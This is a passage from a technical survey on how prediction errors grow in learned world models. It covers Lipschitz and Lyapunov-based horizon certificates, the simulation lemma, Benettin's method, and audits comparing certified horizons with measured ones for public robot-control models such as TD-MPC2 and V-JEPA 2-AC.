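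A planner can also use the bound to check whether its ranking of two plans is reliable. Zhao and colleagues score a plan by the distance between its end state and the goal. The model always ranks two plans correctly if their true distances differ by more than the sum of their errors. If two plans for the cart differ by 10 centimetres, each error must be below 5 centimetres, which limits the horizon to 3 steps.

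### What a bad estimate costs

All of these horizons assume that $L$ and $\delta$ are known. The table shows what happens if the true values are $L = 1.2$ and $\delta = 0.01$ but the engineer uses others. The last column gives the error bound at the certified horizon, computed from the true values.

| Assumed $L$ | Assumed $\delta$ (metres) | Certified steps | Correct error bound (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
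| 1.2 | 0.01 | 6 | 0.099 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 | 7 | 0.129 |
| 1.2 | 0.005 | 8 | 0.165 |
| 1.1 | 0.005 | 11 | 0.322 |
| 1.3 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.074 |
| 1.2 | 0.02 | 3 | 0.036 |

Underestimating $L$ as 1.1 adds only one step to the horizon, but at that step the cart may be 12.9 centimetres from its predicted position, with a wall as little as 10 centimetres away. Underestimating $\delta$ by half is worse, and making both mistakes nearly doubles the horizon and more than triples the possible error. Overestimates only shorten the horizon. When in doubt, it is therefore safer to overestimate, though the resulting horizon may be too short to use.

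The length of the certified horizon depends on how $L$ is obtained. A common shortcut for neural networks is to multiply the norms of all the weight matrices. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) does something similar for models of networks of interacting agents and tools, with an extra factor for the shape of the network. Its estimates ranged from 8.7 to 224.9 per step. In the median run for each of the seven network shapes, the measured error hardly grew between steps 4 and 32, whereas growth by a factor of 8.7 per step would have multiplied it by about $10^{26}$. Five of the 21 runs diverged, but none of those were on the shape with the highest estimate. With $L = 8.7$, the cart's certified horizon would be 2 steps.

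Other authors do not measure the constants. Farzi and colleagues say that their bound therefore describes how errors spread and does not guarantee a limited error in practice. Zhao and colleagues use their bound to decide how much weight to give each step of a training rollout, and they also describe the constants as conditional.

### Why better accuracy adds few steps

When each step amplifies earlier errors ($L > 1$), a more accurate model has only a modestly longer horizon. Reducing the cart's one-step error from 0.01 to 0.001 metres extends the horizon from 6 steps to 16, and another tenfold reduction extends it to 29. With $L = 1$, the first reduction would extend it from 10 steps to 100.

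In *Certified World Models*, Wang shows that this is not just an artefact of a loose bound. The setting is a model with built-in symmetry, whose predictions for a rotated scene should be rotated copies of its predictions for the original. Wang constructs a case in which the transition model is perfect and the encoder makes one mistake: it places the rotated scene's starting state a distance $e_0$ from where it belongs, in a direction where gaps grow at a constant rate $\lambda$ per step. The error after $T$ steps is then exactly

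$$e_T = e_0\,e^{\lambda T},$$

and it reaches the tolerance at

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\varepsilon}{e_0}.$$

In a numerical test with $e_0 = 0.001$, the error matched the formula to about thirteen digits.

For a constant growth factor, $\lambda = \ln L$, or about 0.18 for the cart. With a perfect transition model, the cart's horizon would be 25 steps for a starting error of 1 millimetre and 37 steps for a starting error of 0.1 millimetre. These are worst-case figures, and a particular model may do better if its errors point in harmless directions, but no certificate based only on $e_0$ and $\lambda$ can guarantee a longer horizon. To get a much longer one, a designer has to reduce the error growth, for example with a controller that pulls nearby states together.

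### Why an average growth rate is weaker than a growth factor

Because growth factors can be so pessimistic, researchers often use the growth rate instead, usually estimated from the model's derivatives along a path. If a small gap $g_0$ between two rollouts becomes $g_T$ after $T$ steps, the rate is

$$\lambda_T = \frac1T \ln\frac{g_T}{g_0}.$$

If the growth factor is $L$ at every step, then $\lambda_T \le \ln L$. The converse does not hold, because a low average can include steps with high growth. For example, if the cart's growth factor is 1.44 for five steps of a ten-step plan and 1 for the other five, the average rate is still $\ln 1.2$. The certified horizon is still 6 steps if the five high-growth steps come last, but only 4 if they come first.

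Growth can also be temporary. Consider a vehicle whose state consists of position and velocity, with velocity in metres per step. At each step, both gaps shrink to 0.8 of their size, but the velocity gap also adds to the position gap:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 1\\ 0 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.8, so every gap eventually shrinks by a fifth per step, but a velocity gap of 1 first grows to a total gap of about 2.1 over four steps. If the model's velocity is off by 0.01 in the same direction at every step, the position error passes 0.1 at step 7 and approaches 0.25. A calculation based on the long-run rate would wrongly give the same result as for the cart with $L = 0.8$, an error of at most 0.05 and no limit on the horizon. The correct one-step growth factor is 1.44, the most that $A$ can stretch any gap, and it certifies a short but sound horizon of 4 steps.

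Pervez and Locatello (2026), in *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts*, argue that temporary growth of this kind causes much of the error in learned simulators of physical systems. It occurs when the directions in which gaps grow or shrink are not at right angles. It can also build up when these directions change from step to step. For example, alternating between the matrices

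$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0\\ 2 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

multiplies a gap by about 4.5 every two steps, although all the eigenvalues are 0.5. (If the growth factor itself were below 1 at every step, no gap could grow even briefly.) Pervez and Locatello added training penalties against both effects. On a wave equation whose solutions are not chaotic, the penalties made one network slightly less accurate over short rollouts and more accurate over long ones. That is some evidence for their explanation, though penalties of this sort may help in other ways too.

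$L$ can also exceed 1 when the average rate is zero. If the vehicle's gaps do not shrink, so that both 0.8s in $A$ become 1, the long-run rate is zero, but the velocity errors still add up, and so do the position errors they cause. The position error reaches 0.1 at step 5, not step 10.

One can allow for temporary growth with a constant multiplier, or prefactor, $\kappa$. The error from a starting gap is then at most $\kappa\,e_0\,e^{\lambda T}$, so the horizon becomes

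$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\varepsilon}{\kappa e_0} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\varepsilon}{e_0} - \frac{\ln\kappa}{\lambda}.$$

Wang derives $\kappa = 1/\sin\theta$ for linear growth, where $\theta$ is the angle between the fastest-growing direction and the space of the others. At a right angle, $\kappa$ is 1 and has no effect. When $\theta$ is small, a small error can contain a large component in the fastest-growing direction, which components in the other directions mostly cancel at first.

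In practice, the prefactor $\kappa$ can be large. Wang found a median of about 12 for Lorenz-96, a simple 40-variable model of the atmosphere. For a pretrained model of a simulated walking robot, the median was 21 when measured over 120 steps and 49 over 200. Both robot measurements passed the same convergence check despite this difference, so the true value is uncertain. A prefactor of 12 would shorten the cart's 25-step horizon for a 1-millimetre starting error to 11 steps, and a prefactor of 49 would shorten it to 3. Wang also reports that errors in practice do not usually point in the worst direction, so the full deduction may be unnecessary for a typical plan, but a guarantee would still have to include it. Wang's work on conformal trust horizons computes a raw horizon from the one-step error and a growth rate, then calibrates it on held-out data.

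### Bounding predicted reward instead of state error

A different result, the simulation lemma, bounds the error in predicted reward. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect as much reward as possible. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. As Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, present it, each reward lies between 0 and 1. The model's expected reward is off by at most $\eta_R$ at any state. Its probabilities for the next state differ from the real ones by at most $\eta_T$, summed over all possible next states. For any fixed way of choosing actions, the value error is then at most

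$$\frac{\eta_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\eta_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This bound has no growth factor. The proof uses only how much probability the model puts on the wrong next states, regardless of how far apart the states are, and assumes the worst about the rewards that follow. The bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, so it soon becomes useless. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\eta_T = 0.02$ and exact rewards, it allows an error of 99, although no value can exceed 100.

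Lobel and Parr found that the standard proof adds new probability error at every step even after the total has passed 100%. They track the overlap between the real and predicted distributions instead. At least a fraction $1 - \eta_T/2$ of it survives each step, so after $t$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-\eta_T/2)^t$. This leads to the smaller bound

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\eta_R}{1-\gamma(1-\eta_T/2)},$$

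which is about 50 in the same example. They also construct a case that attains it exactly. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this that improvements will have to come from how developers train models, since the analysis has no slack left.

For the cart, the simulation lemma is nearly empty. A model that is off by one centimetre at every step never predicts exactly the right position, so $\eta_T$ takes its maximum value of 2, just as it would for an error of a kilometre. Asadi and colleagues make the same point about probability differences in general and measure the distance between distributions by how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. They can then bound the value error too, if reward changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance:

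$$\frac{\gamma K\delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L)}.$$

The derivation requires $\gamma L < 1$. The cart's growth factor is 1.2, so the discount factor would have to be below 0.83, which corresponds to an effective horizon of less than 6 steps.

The simulation lemma suits systems with a few distinct outcomes, where the overlap argument can also help assess safety. Suppose a robot crashes with probability 1% at each step, never recovers from a crash, and has a model that never predicts one. The real and predicted one-step probabilities differ by a total of only $\eta_T = 0.02$. After 50 steps, the probability that the real robot has crashed is about 40%, while the predicted probability is still zero. Someone who knew only that $\eta_T$ was at most 0.02 could guarantee that the real and predicted crash probabilities differ by at most 5 percentage points over 5 steps, but not over 6.

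## Estimating error growth from the learned model

Researchers usually calculate the growth rate from the learned model because software can compute a neural network's derivatives at any state. They then assume that real errors grow at a similar rate.

### Benettin's method

The standard procedure is Benettin's method, which follows a tiny gap between two rollouts. *On the relationship between equilibria and dynamics in large, random neuronal networks* (2025) contains a recent description. At a state $z$, the model's Jacobian $J(z)$ is the matrix of derivatives of each component of the next state with respect to each component of the current one. One step turns a tiny gap $v$ into $J(z)v$. Starting with a gap $v_0$ of length 1, the method repeats two operations along a rollout $z_0, z_1, \dots$:

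$$s_t = \|J(z_t)\,v_t\|, \qquad v_{t+1} = \frac{J(z_t)\,v_t}{s_t}.$$

The first measures how much the step stretches the gap, and the second rescales the gap to length 1. The growth rate over $T$ steps is the average of the logarithms:

$$\lambda_T = \frac1T \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \ln s_t .$$

Without rescaling, the gap would soon become too large or too small for accurate arithmetic. Rescaling does not change the answer, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

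The cat map, a standard test case, is simple enough to do by hand. It moves points around a unit square whose opposite edges are joined, sending $(x,y)$ to $(2x+y,\ x+y)$ and dropping any whole numbers. Its Jacobian is the same everywhere:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The initial gap is $v_0 = (1,0)$. The first step turns it into $(2,1)$, which has length 2.236 and logarithm 0.805. Rescaling the gap to length 1 gives $(0.894, 0.447)$. The second step turns this into $(2.236, 1.342)$, which has length 2.608 and logarithm 0.958. The average of the two logarithms is 0.882.

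The long-run rate is the logarithm of the larger eigenvalue, $\ln 2.618 = 0.962$. From the third step on, every logarithm is 0.962 to three decimals, but the low first value lowers the ten-step average to 0.946. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) therefore includes a warm-up period before averaging begins. This makes sense for estimating the long-run rate, but a ten-step plan may consist entirely of steps that a warm-up would discard.

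A system with $n$ variables has $n$ growth rates, called its Lyapunov spectrum. Finding more than the largest requires following several gaps at once. Left alone, they would all turn towards the fastest-growing direction, so the method regularly makes them perpendicular again with a QR decomposition. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) explains why this works: the area spanned by two gaps grows at the sum of the two largest rates, the volume spanned by three at the sum of the three largest, and so on. The method can skip the correction at some steps, as long as the gaps stay numerically distinct.

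The largest singular value of each Jacobian measures how much that step alone can stretch a gap. *Advantages of biologically-inspired adaptive neural activation in RNNs during learning* (2020) warns against estimating error growth from these values alone, because the direction that one step stretches most may not be the direction that the next step stretches most. Suppose one step doubles horizontal gaps and halves vertical ones, and the next does the opposite. Each has a largest singular value of 2, but after both steps every gap is back to its original length. The summary algorithm in *Certified World Models* uses the singular values of a single Jacobian, but Wang used Benettin's method for the Lorenz-96 experiments in the same paper.

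### What the number describes

Benettin's method measures how the learned model amplifies small errors near one of its own rollouts. The real system affects the result only through the training data. For example, the model from the previous section that always places the ball at the top of the hill has no error growth, even though the real ball rolls away.

A model can also predict well but have the wrong derivatives. If its predictions contain a ripple of height 0.001 that repeats every 0.006 units, the one-step error is at most 0.001, but the derivative is off by up to about 1. According to *Watch your neighbors* (2026), a learned model must visit states as often as the real system does, and have the right Jacobians at those states, to recover the real rates. Models trained in the ordinary way on noisy data reproduced the rates poorly, especially the negative ones.

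*Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching* (Kang, Nguyen and Bui-Thanh, 2026) tests this on the Lorenz system, a set of three equations for convection in air that is a standard example of chaos. The system's largest growth rate is about 0.904 per unit of time, so with steps of 0.01 a typical gap grows by only 0.9% per step. A one-step training score therefore hardly constrains the growth rate. A network trained only to match the next state had a typical one-step error of about 0.03, in a system whose variables range over tens of units, but its rollouts reached values of around 1,000.

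Kang and colleagues reduced the error in the largest rate to about 0.009 by also fitting the true Jacobians, and to about 0.001 by using Jacobians at randomly shifted states. A third version also fitted the true second derivatives, and its largest rate was within 0.003 of the true value. But when they repeated the training with five random seeds, four of the resulting networks had badly wrong rates for some starting states. All these methods need a simulator that supplies derivatives, because a physical robot doesn't supply them.

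A latent model's long-run growth rates are easier to interpret than its latent distances because the rates do not depend on the units of measurement. Oeri and Goluskin (2022), in *Convex computation of maximal Lyapunov exponents*, note that any norm gives the same value. More broadly, a smooth, invertible change of coordinates does not change the rates, and *Replicating chaotic dynamics from sparse sensors with recurrent latent states* (2026) uses this fact to compare a latent model's spectrum with the true one. However, the horizon still depends on a tolerance in latent units, and a short-run rate can change with the coordinates.

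### What an interval around the rate misses

Wang reports the growth rate with an interval. If the stretches $\ln s_t$ behave like a stationary series whose distant terms are nearly independent, the half-width for $n$ steps and an error probability $p$ is approximately

$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/p)}{n}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much the stretches vary, including their correlation over time. For the cart, a rate of $0.18 \pm 0.02$ would give a horizon of between 23 and 28 steps if the tolerance is 100 times the starting error. If the interval includes zero, the procedure abstains, because the horizon formula would divide by a number that could be zero.

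Running the model four times as long halves the width of the interval. But the extra steps come from the model, so an engineer can make the interval arbitrarily narrow without collecting more data from the real system. If the model is wrong, the result is a precise estimate of the wrong rate. Wang acknowledges this and relies on the network's design, rather than the interval, for correctness. The Lorenz systems allow an independent check because their equations fix the sum of all the growth rates, but an engineer rarely knows this sum for a robot.

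### Short windows and long ones

As $T$ grows, the finite-time rate $\lambda_T$ approaches a limit, the asymptotic Lyapunov exponent $\lambda_1$. A theorem by Valery Oseledets implies that this limit is the same for almost every starting state on one attractor, the set of states the system settles into. The finite-time rate, however, depends on both the starting state and the length of the window. In one learned Lorenz model, Wang found a rate of about 3.7 in an early window, four times the long-run value. Wang treats this rate as an artefact, which is right for estimating $\lambda_1$, but the model does amplify errors that fast for a plan that starts at that state. Long windows are also a problem because the average often converges extremely slowly in chaotic systems, as Oeri and Goluskin point out.

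To avoid relying on one window, Wang estimated $\lambda_1$ by starting pairs of rollouts with gaps of different sizes and counting the steps until each gap reached a fixed threshold. If gaps grow exponentially, shrinking the starting gap by a constant factor adds the same number of steps each time, and Wang could calculate the growth rate from that number. Wang applied this method to ordinary networks trained on one-step predictions, with three training seeds per system.

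| System | True rate | Rate in the learned models | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hénon map (two variables) | 0.419 per step | 0.45 to 0.47 | 3 of 3 |
| Lorenz system | 0.906 per unit of time | 0.90 to 0.95 | 3 of 3 |
| Rössler system (three variables) | 0.071 per unit of time | 0.065 to 0.066 | 2 of 3 |

A separate experiment on the Lorenz system gave 0.895, 0.919 and 0.977. The Rössler estimates are slightly anti-conservative, because a rate 8% too low makes the horizon about 9% too long. These results are much better than those from the network that Kang and colleagues trained only on next states. This may be partly because they started their rollouts away from the attractor, where their network had seen no data.

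Wang explains the good results by a continuity argument. A small change to a model can make its asymptotic exponent drop abruptly, but over a fixed number of steps the rate depends continuously on the Jacobians along the path. If the model's Jacobians are within $\eta$ of the real ones, and its path is within $\eta'$ of the real path, then

$$|\hat\lambda_T - \lambda_T| \le C(\eta + \eta').$$

For $C$ not to grow with $T$, the fastest-growing direction must also stay clearly separated from the others. Wang neither verifies this for the learned models nor estimates $C$. The condition on the paths is also a problem, because a horizon is supposed to establish how long the model's path stays near the real one. The Rössler results do fit the argument. The estimated rate was about 44% too high with less training, and the error fell to about 8% with more. Some of the remaining error comes from the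 estimation method, which is off by 9 to 10% even on the true equations.

### The adapted-metric certificate

Theorem B′ of *Certified World Models* replaces the average rate with a bound on the growth from every state in a region. The growth factor $L$ is such a bound too, but its value depends on how one measures distance. The theorem allows a different way of measuring distance at each state. A symmetric matrix $P(z)$ with positive eigenvalues assigns each gap $v$ at state $z$ the squared length $v^\top P(z)\,v$. Suppose that for some $\Lambda \ge 1$ and every state $z$ in the region,

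$$J(z)^\top P(\hat f(z))\, J(z) \;\preceq\; \Lambda^2 P(z).$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means that the inequality holds for every gap $v$ after multiplying by $v^\top$ on the left and $v$ on the right. In other words, one step increases the new length of a gap by a factor of at most $\Lambda$, and $T$ steps by at most $\Lambda^T$. Converting from ordinary length to the new length and back costs at most a factor of $\sqrt\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the largest eigenvalue of $P$ anywhere in the region divided by the smallest. A starting error $e_0$ therefore grows to at most $\sqrt\kappa\,\Lambda^T e_0$. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and $\Lambda > 1$, the certified horizon is

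$$T = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(\varepsilon/e_0) - \tfrac12 \ln\kappa}{\ln\Lambda} \right\rfloor .$$

To see what the choice of $P$ can gain, take the vehicle from the previous section but let its gaps grow by 1.2 per step instead of shrinking:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 1\\ 0 & 1.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

In this example, the tolerance is 100 times the starting error. Measured by ordinary length, a gap can grow by a factor of 1.8 in one step, so the certified horizon is 7 steps. If velocity gaps instead count five times as heavily as position gaps, $P$ has 1 and 25 on its diagonal, $\Lambda$ is about 1.30, $\sqrt\kappa$ is 5, and the certified horizon is 11 steps. The true worst-case horizon is 12 steps. Using only the long-run rate, $\ln 1.2$, would give 25 steps, because that rate leaves out the temporary growth.

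### From tested points to a region

A computer can test the inequality at only finitely many states. To extend it to the region, one needs to know how quickly the Jacobian changes between them. Suppose every state in the region is within a distance $h$ of a tested state, and the Jacobian changes by at most $L_J$ per unit of distance. With a constant $P$, the inequality then holds throughout the region for

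$$\Lambda_{\text{region}} = \Lambda_{\text{points}} + \sqrt\kappa\, L_J\, h .$$

If $P$ varies, there is a further term proportional to $h$.

The extra term can be large. Wang obtained $L_J = 21.7$ for a learned model of Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm that has to swing itself upright. With $\kappa = 1$ and $h = 0.01$, a factor of 1.10 at the tested points would become 1.32 for the region, and the horizon would shrink by about two thirds. If the state has four variables that each range over one unit, a regular grid needs about 100 million points to have one within $h = 0.01$ of every state. With 40 such variables, it needs about $10^{100}$.

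### Testing the premises

The theorem requires the model's rollouts to stay inside the region. Some latent models meet this condition by design because their outputs are bounded. For other models it has to be proved, and it can fail, as it did for the Lorenz network whose rollouts reached 1,000. The theorem also assumes a model without actions. Using it with a planner would require the inequality to hold with the same $P$ for every action the planner might choose.

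The Jacobian must be continuous, and extending the inequality to a region requires a limit on how fast the Jacobian changes. This excludes networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit whose slope jumps from 0 to 1. Smooth networks can meet these requirements, but collisions are a problem here too, because the Jacobian of a network that models a collision accurately changes very quickly near the point of contact.

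Jacobians describe only infinitely small gaps between states, so the bound is a linear approximation. It extends to gaps of any size if $P$ is constant and the region contains the straight line between any two of its states. Adding up the Jacobian's effect along that line then shows that the distance between the two states, measured with $P$, grows by at most $\Lambda$ per step.

A more serious limitation is that the bound contains no term for the difference between the model and reality. It covers an error in the starting state and assumes that the model makes no further errors. With a constant $P$ and a one-step error of at most $\delta$, a bound for the real system would be

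$$e_H \le \sqrt\kappa\,\Big(\Lambda^H e_0 + \delta\,\big(1 + \Lambda + \dots + \Lambda^{H-1}\big)\Big).$$

With a starting error of 1 millimetre, the certified horizon for the cart is 25 steps, as before. Adding a one-step error of 1 millimetre reduces it to 15 steps, and a one-step error of 1 centimetre reduces it to 5. A certificate that is sound for the model can therefore give a horizon five times too long for the real cart.

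The bound can also only be so tight, because Theorem B′ has to hold for every path in the region, so $\ln\Lambda$ cannot be lower than the growth rate on the most unstable path. Oeri and Goluskin note that this rate is usually strictly higher than the typical rate on a chaotic attractor. However, *Remote state estimation problem* (2020) proves that for a related quantity, the channel capacity needed to track a system from a distance, any choice of $P$ gives a valid bound and the best choices come arbitrarily close to the exact value.

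For example, the Hénon map sends $(x,y)$ to $(1 - 1.4x^2 + y,\ 0.3x)$. One point on its attractor, at $x \approx 0.63$, maps to itself, and errors near it grow at a rate of about 0.65 per step, compared with a typical rate of 0.419. Any rate certified for a region containing that point must therefore be at least about 1.6 times the typical rate, even with a perfect model and the best possible $P$.

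### How tight the certificate was in tests

Wang first tested the certificate on the cat map, where the Jacobian is the same everywhere, so all paths have the same growth rate. For the true map, the certified rate equalled the true rate to machine precision. Across ten training seeds, networks trained to imitate the map had certified rates 1.17 to 1.26 times the true rate, which makes the horizon about 15 to 21% too short. On a nonlinear variant of the cat map, the certified rate was 1.06 times the true rate.

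The Hénon map was harder, with a certified rate 3.16 times the true one. The horizon would therefore be less than a third as long as it should be. The plain growth factor would do about as well, because one step near the edge of the attractor can stretch a gap by a factor of about 3.7, and $\ln 3.7$ is 3.1 times the true rate. Searching for a better $P$ therefore seems to have gained very little. The difficulty is that growth directions change from place to place. A horizontal gap shrinks to 0.3 of its length at $x = 0$ but grows to 3.4 times its length at $x = 1.2$.

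Wang's procedure checks for this problem with the cone margin, which tests whether directions close to the fastest-growing one stay close to it after each step. The margin was +0.6 for the cat map and −26.9 for Hénon. When the margin is negative, the procedure abstains and falls back on a bootstrap, which estimates the growth rate from resampled blocks of a path. On Hénon, the bootstrap gave a horizon of 10 steps, and the true horizon was 13. Across the four main systems, the reported horizon was no longer than the true one in all 36 combinations of system, training seed and tolerance.

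The certificate also abstained on the Lorenz system, the Rössler system and the 40-variable Lorenz-96 system, because the allowance for states between the tested points made the bound useless. On these systems, the fallback horizon was longer than the true horizon in 3 of 9 cases. Wang takes this as evidence that the certificate was right to abstain. It also shows that the fallback is not sound, though nine cases are too few for a reliable failure rate. So far, the only tight certificates for learned models are for the cat map and its relatives, which are much simpler than a robot.

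### Structure and scale on Lorenz-96

If the certificate abstains, an engineer has only the estimated growth rates, and their accuracy depends on the network. Wang compared three types of network on Lorenz-96, whose 40 variables form a ring:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = (x_{i+1} - x_{i-2})\,x_{i-1} - x_i + 8 .$$

The same rule applies at every position, so shifting all the values around the ring shifts the outcome by the same number of positions. The first type of network, a cyclic convolutional network, has this symmetry built in because it uses the same weights at every position. The second was a dense network, in which every output can depend on every input. The third was a recurrent network, which also carries a hidden memory from step to step. All three trained on the same data and on rollouts of several steps. Wang had found that one-step training gave accurate predictions but a poor spectrum.

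The table gives the results of ten training runs per network. An $R^2$ of 1 means the network recovered all 40 rates exactly, and a negative value means using the average rate for all 40 would have been more accurate.

| Network | Median $R^2$ | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, shift-symmetric | 0.99 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Dense | −1.38 | −2.76 to −0.42 |
| Recurrent | −0.29 | −0.35 to −0.05 |

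The dense network predicted well, with a one-step error similar to the convolutional network's and forecasts that stayed useful for about as long. But its largest growth rate was about three times too high. Wang attributes this error to noise in the dense network's Jacobian, which has 1,600 entries to learn, most of which should be close to zero. The convolutional network's Jacobian has far fewer independent entries. An inflated rate makes the horizon too short, which is a conservative error, but it leads to extra measurements if the horizon determines when to observe the system.

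The recurrent network failed for a different reason. Its memory is part of its state, so it has growth rates for the memory as well as the 40 variables. The extra rates are harmless if they are all well below the real ones. With 12 variables, the highest extra rate was about −49, far below the lowest real rate of −3.9, and the network recovered the spectrum well. With 40 variables, the highest extra rate rose to about −0.3, and the two sets of rates became mixed. The model in *Replicating chaotic dynamics from sparse sensors with recurrent latent states* has the same complication, because its internal state has many more dimensions than the latent state it predicts.

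Wang concludes that structure, not scale, recovers the spectrum. The experiment supports the claim about structure better than the claim about scale. It varied the number of variables from 12 to 40, and all three network types did about equally well up to 28, apart from some poor runs of the recurrent network. At 40 variables, it did not vary the size of the dense network or the amount of data, so a larger dense network or more data might have closed the gap. The experiment also does not separate the effect of symmetry from that of locality. The convolutional network also assumes that each variable depends only on its neighbours, and that assumption alone removes most of the entries a dense network has to learn. Testing a network with local connections but separate weights at each position would separate the two effects.

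Even the convolutional network was less accurate on the largest growth rate, which matters most for a horizon. Its error in that rate ranged from 2 to 24% in the first three runs. A rate that is 24% too low would make the horizon about 32% too long.

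## Where growth estimates and measured errors disagree

A horizon depends on the size of the initial error as well as its growth rate, so even an exact growth rate is not enough to determine it. The cart's horizon is 25 steps for an initial error of 1 millimetre but 3 steps for an initial error of 5 centimetres. If the first prediction is off by 12 centimetres, which exceeds the tolerance of 10 centimetres, the horizon is zero whatever the growth rate.

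A negative rate can be just as misleading. Suppose a model of the cart shrinks every gap between two rollouts to 0.8 of its size at each step, but also places the cart 3 centimetres too far to the left each time. The rollout error is then 3.0, 5.4, 7.3, 8.9 and 10.1 centimetres over the first five steps, and levels off at 15. Benettin's method would still return a rate of −0.22 per step, because it compares two rollouts of the same model and the constant offset cancels out.

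### An audit of 84 public models

TD-MPC2 learns a latent transition model and a policy, which picks an action for each latent state. Its developers have published trained models for simulated control tasks such as walking and balancing a pole. In *Certified World Models*, Wang audited 84 of these models, three for each of 28 tasks, by comparing a horizon computed from the growth rate with one measured in the simulator.

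To get the growth rate, Wang let each model's own policy choose the actions, so that every latent state had exactly one successor, and then applied Benettin's method. This took no new training and no access to the simulator. If the rate $\lambda$ was clearly positive, the certified horizon was

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon},$$

with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ in the main comparison. For the measured horizon, Wang started rollouts from 100 points, compared them with the true simulator, and took the median number of steps until the relative latent error exceeded 0.2.

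These two horizons measure slightly different things. The formula uses $\varepsilon$ as the starting error and counts the steps until it has grown fivefold, to full size, while the test uses $\varepsilon$ as the tolerance. Under steady growth, they agree only if the error starts near 0.04, and the formula includes no check that it does. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the certified horizon longer and the measured one shorter. In a separate experiment on Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm, the measured horizon was 0.93 times the certified one at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ but only 0.42 times at $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

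In the first 15 models Wang tested, the certified horizon was close to the measured one where errors grew fast. At growth rates of 0.25 to 0.30 per step, the measured horizon was 0.83 to 1.02 times the certified one. Wang then fixed a rule for including further tasks and ran the same procedure on the other 69 models, but the pattern did not hold.

The procedure abstained on 42 of the 84 models because the estimated growth rate was not clearly positive. For 13 of these models, the rollouts were stable, and at least half of the rollouts stayed within the threshold for the whole test. For the other 29, the error exceeded the threshold anyway, much as it does for the cart with the constant offset.

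The certified horizon was usually too long for the 42 models that received one. The median ratio of measured to certified horizon was 0.50 for models with growth rates of at least 0.25 and 0.33 for those with lower rates. Only 11 measured horizons fell between two thirds and one and a half times the certified length. Those 11 models had growth rates from 0.01 to 0.39, so a high growth rate did not indicate a reliable certificate.

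The starting level of the error seems to explain much of this. In 25 of the 42 models, the typical rollout exceeded the threshold within three steps, before growth could matter much. In 15 others, the typical rollout took at least five steps to exceed it, so growth had time to determine the horizon. The median ratio for these 15 was 0.94, and 8 of them had ratios between two thirds and one and a half.

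Wang acknowledges making this split after seeing the results. The split also sorts the models by their measured horizon, which is the numerator of the ratio, so leaving out those with short horizons is bound to raise the median. The median is 0.53 without the models that failed within one step, 0.68 without those that failed within two steps, and 0.90 without those that failed within three. An engineer who knows a model's measured horizon well enough to group it correctly no longer needs the estimate.

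The results at tighter tolerances are better evidence for the explanation. If the level of the error is the problem, a tighter tolerance should make more models fail almost immediately. The number that failed within three steps rose from 25 to 31 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and to 39 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

The individual ratios are less certain than they look, because all 100 starting points for each model came from one episode. When Wang used other episodes, the ratios for three walking models, originally 0.94, 0.95 and 1.02, ranged from 0.16 to 1.10. When the certified horizon is about six steps, a one-step difference changes the ratio by 0.16.

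Larger models did not have better certificates. Among TD-MPC2 models trained on 30 tasks at once, the growth rate for walking was negative at 1 and 48 million parameters and positive at 5, 19 and 317 million. Each size had only one trained model, so the pattern may be partly due to chance.

### Two models that work from camera images

Wang also audited LeWorldModel on a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, with the action held at zero. The estimated rate was 0.0013 per step with an interval that included zero, so the procedure abstained. Without the interval, the formula would have given a horizon of more than 1,200 steps. The actual error was 0.17 after one step and exceeded 0.2 after one or two.

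V-JEPA 2-AC, a model from Meta for controlling robot arms, is much larger, with about a billion parameters in its encoder and 360,448 numbers in its latent state. With the action again held at zero, five runs of Benettin's method gave growth rates between 0.176 and 0.180 per step, so the estimate was stable and clearly positive. The certified horizon was about 9 steps.

Wang then compared the model's predictions with 40 recorded episodes of a real robot. The median error was 0.63 after a single step, three times the threshold, so the measured horizon was zero. Over eight steps the error grew from 0.62 to 0.77, at about a sixth of the estimated rate.

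The estimated rate may still be right for tiny errors, because Jacobians describe only those. An error of 0.6 is probably far outside the range where the linear approximation holds. The rate was also estimated from rollouts with zero actions, while the real robot was moving.

The threshold of 0.2, which Wang carried over from the TD-MPC2 audit, is arguably too strict for this latent space, since the model's error of 0.63 is still lower than the 0.74 from repeating the last observed latent state. But a tolerance of 0.8, loose enough to accept the eight-step predictions, would also accept a forecast in which nothing moves.

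### The ANYmal D study

These audits covered models that other people had trained. Learning what determines a model's growth rate requires training many models on the same data. Singh (2026) did this for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*.

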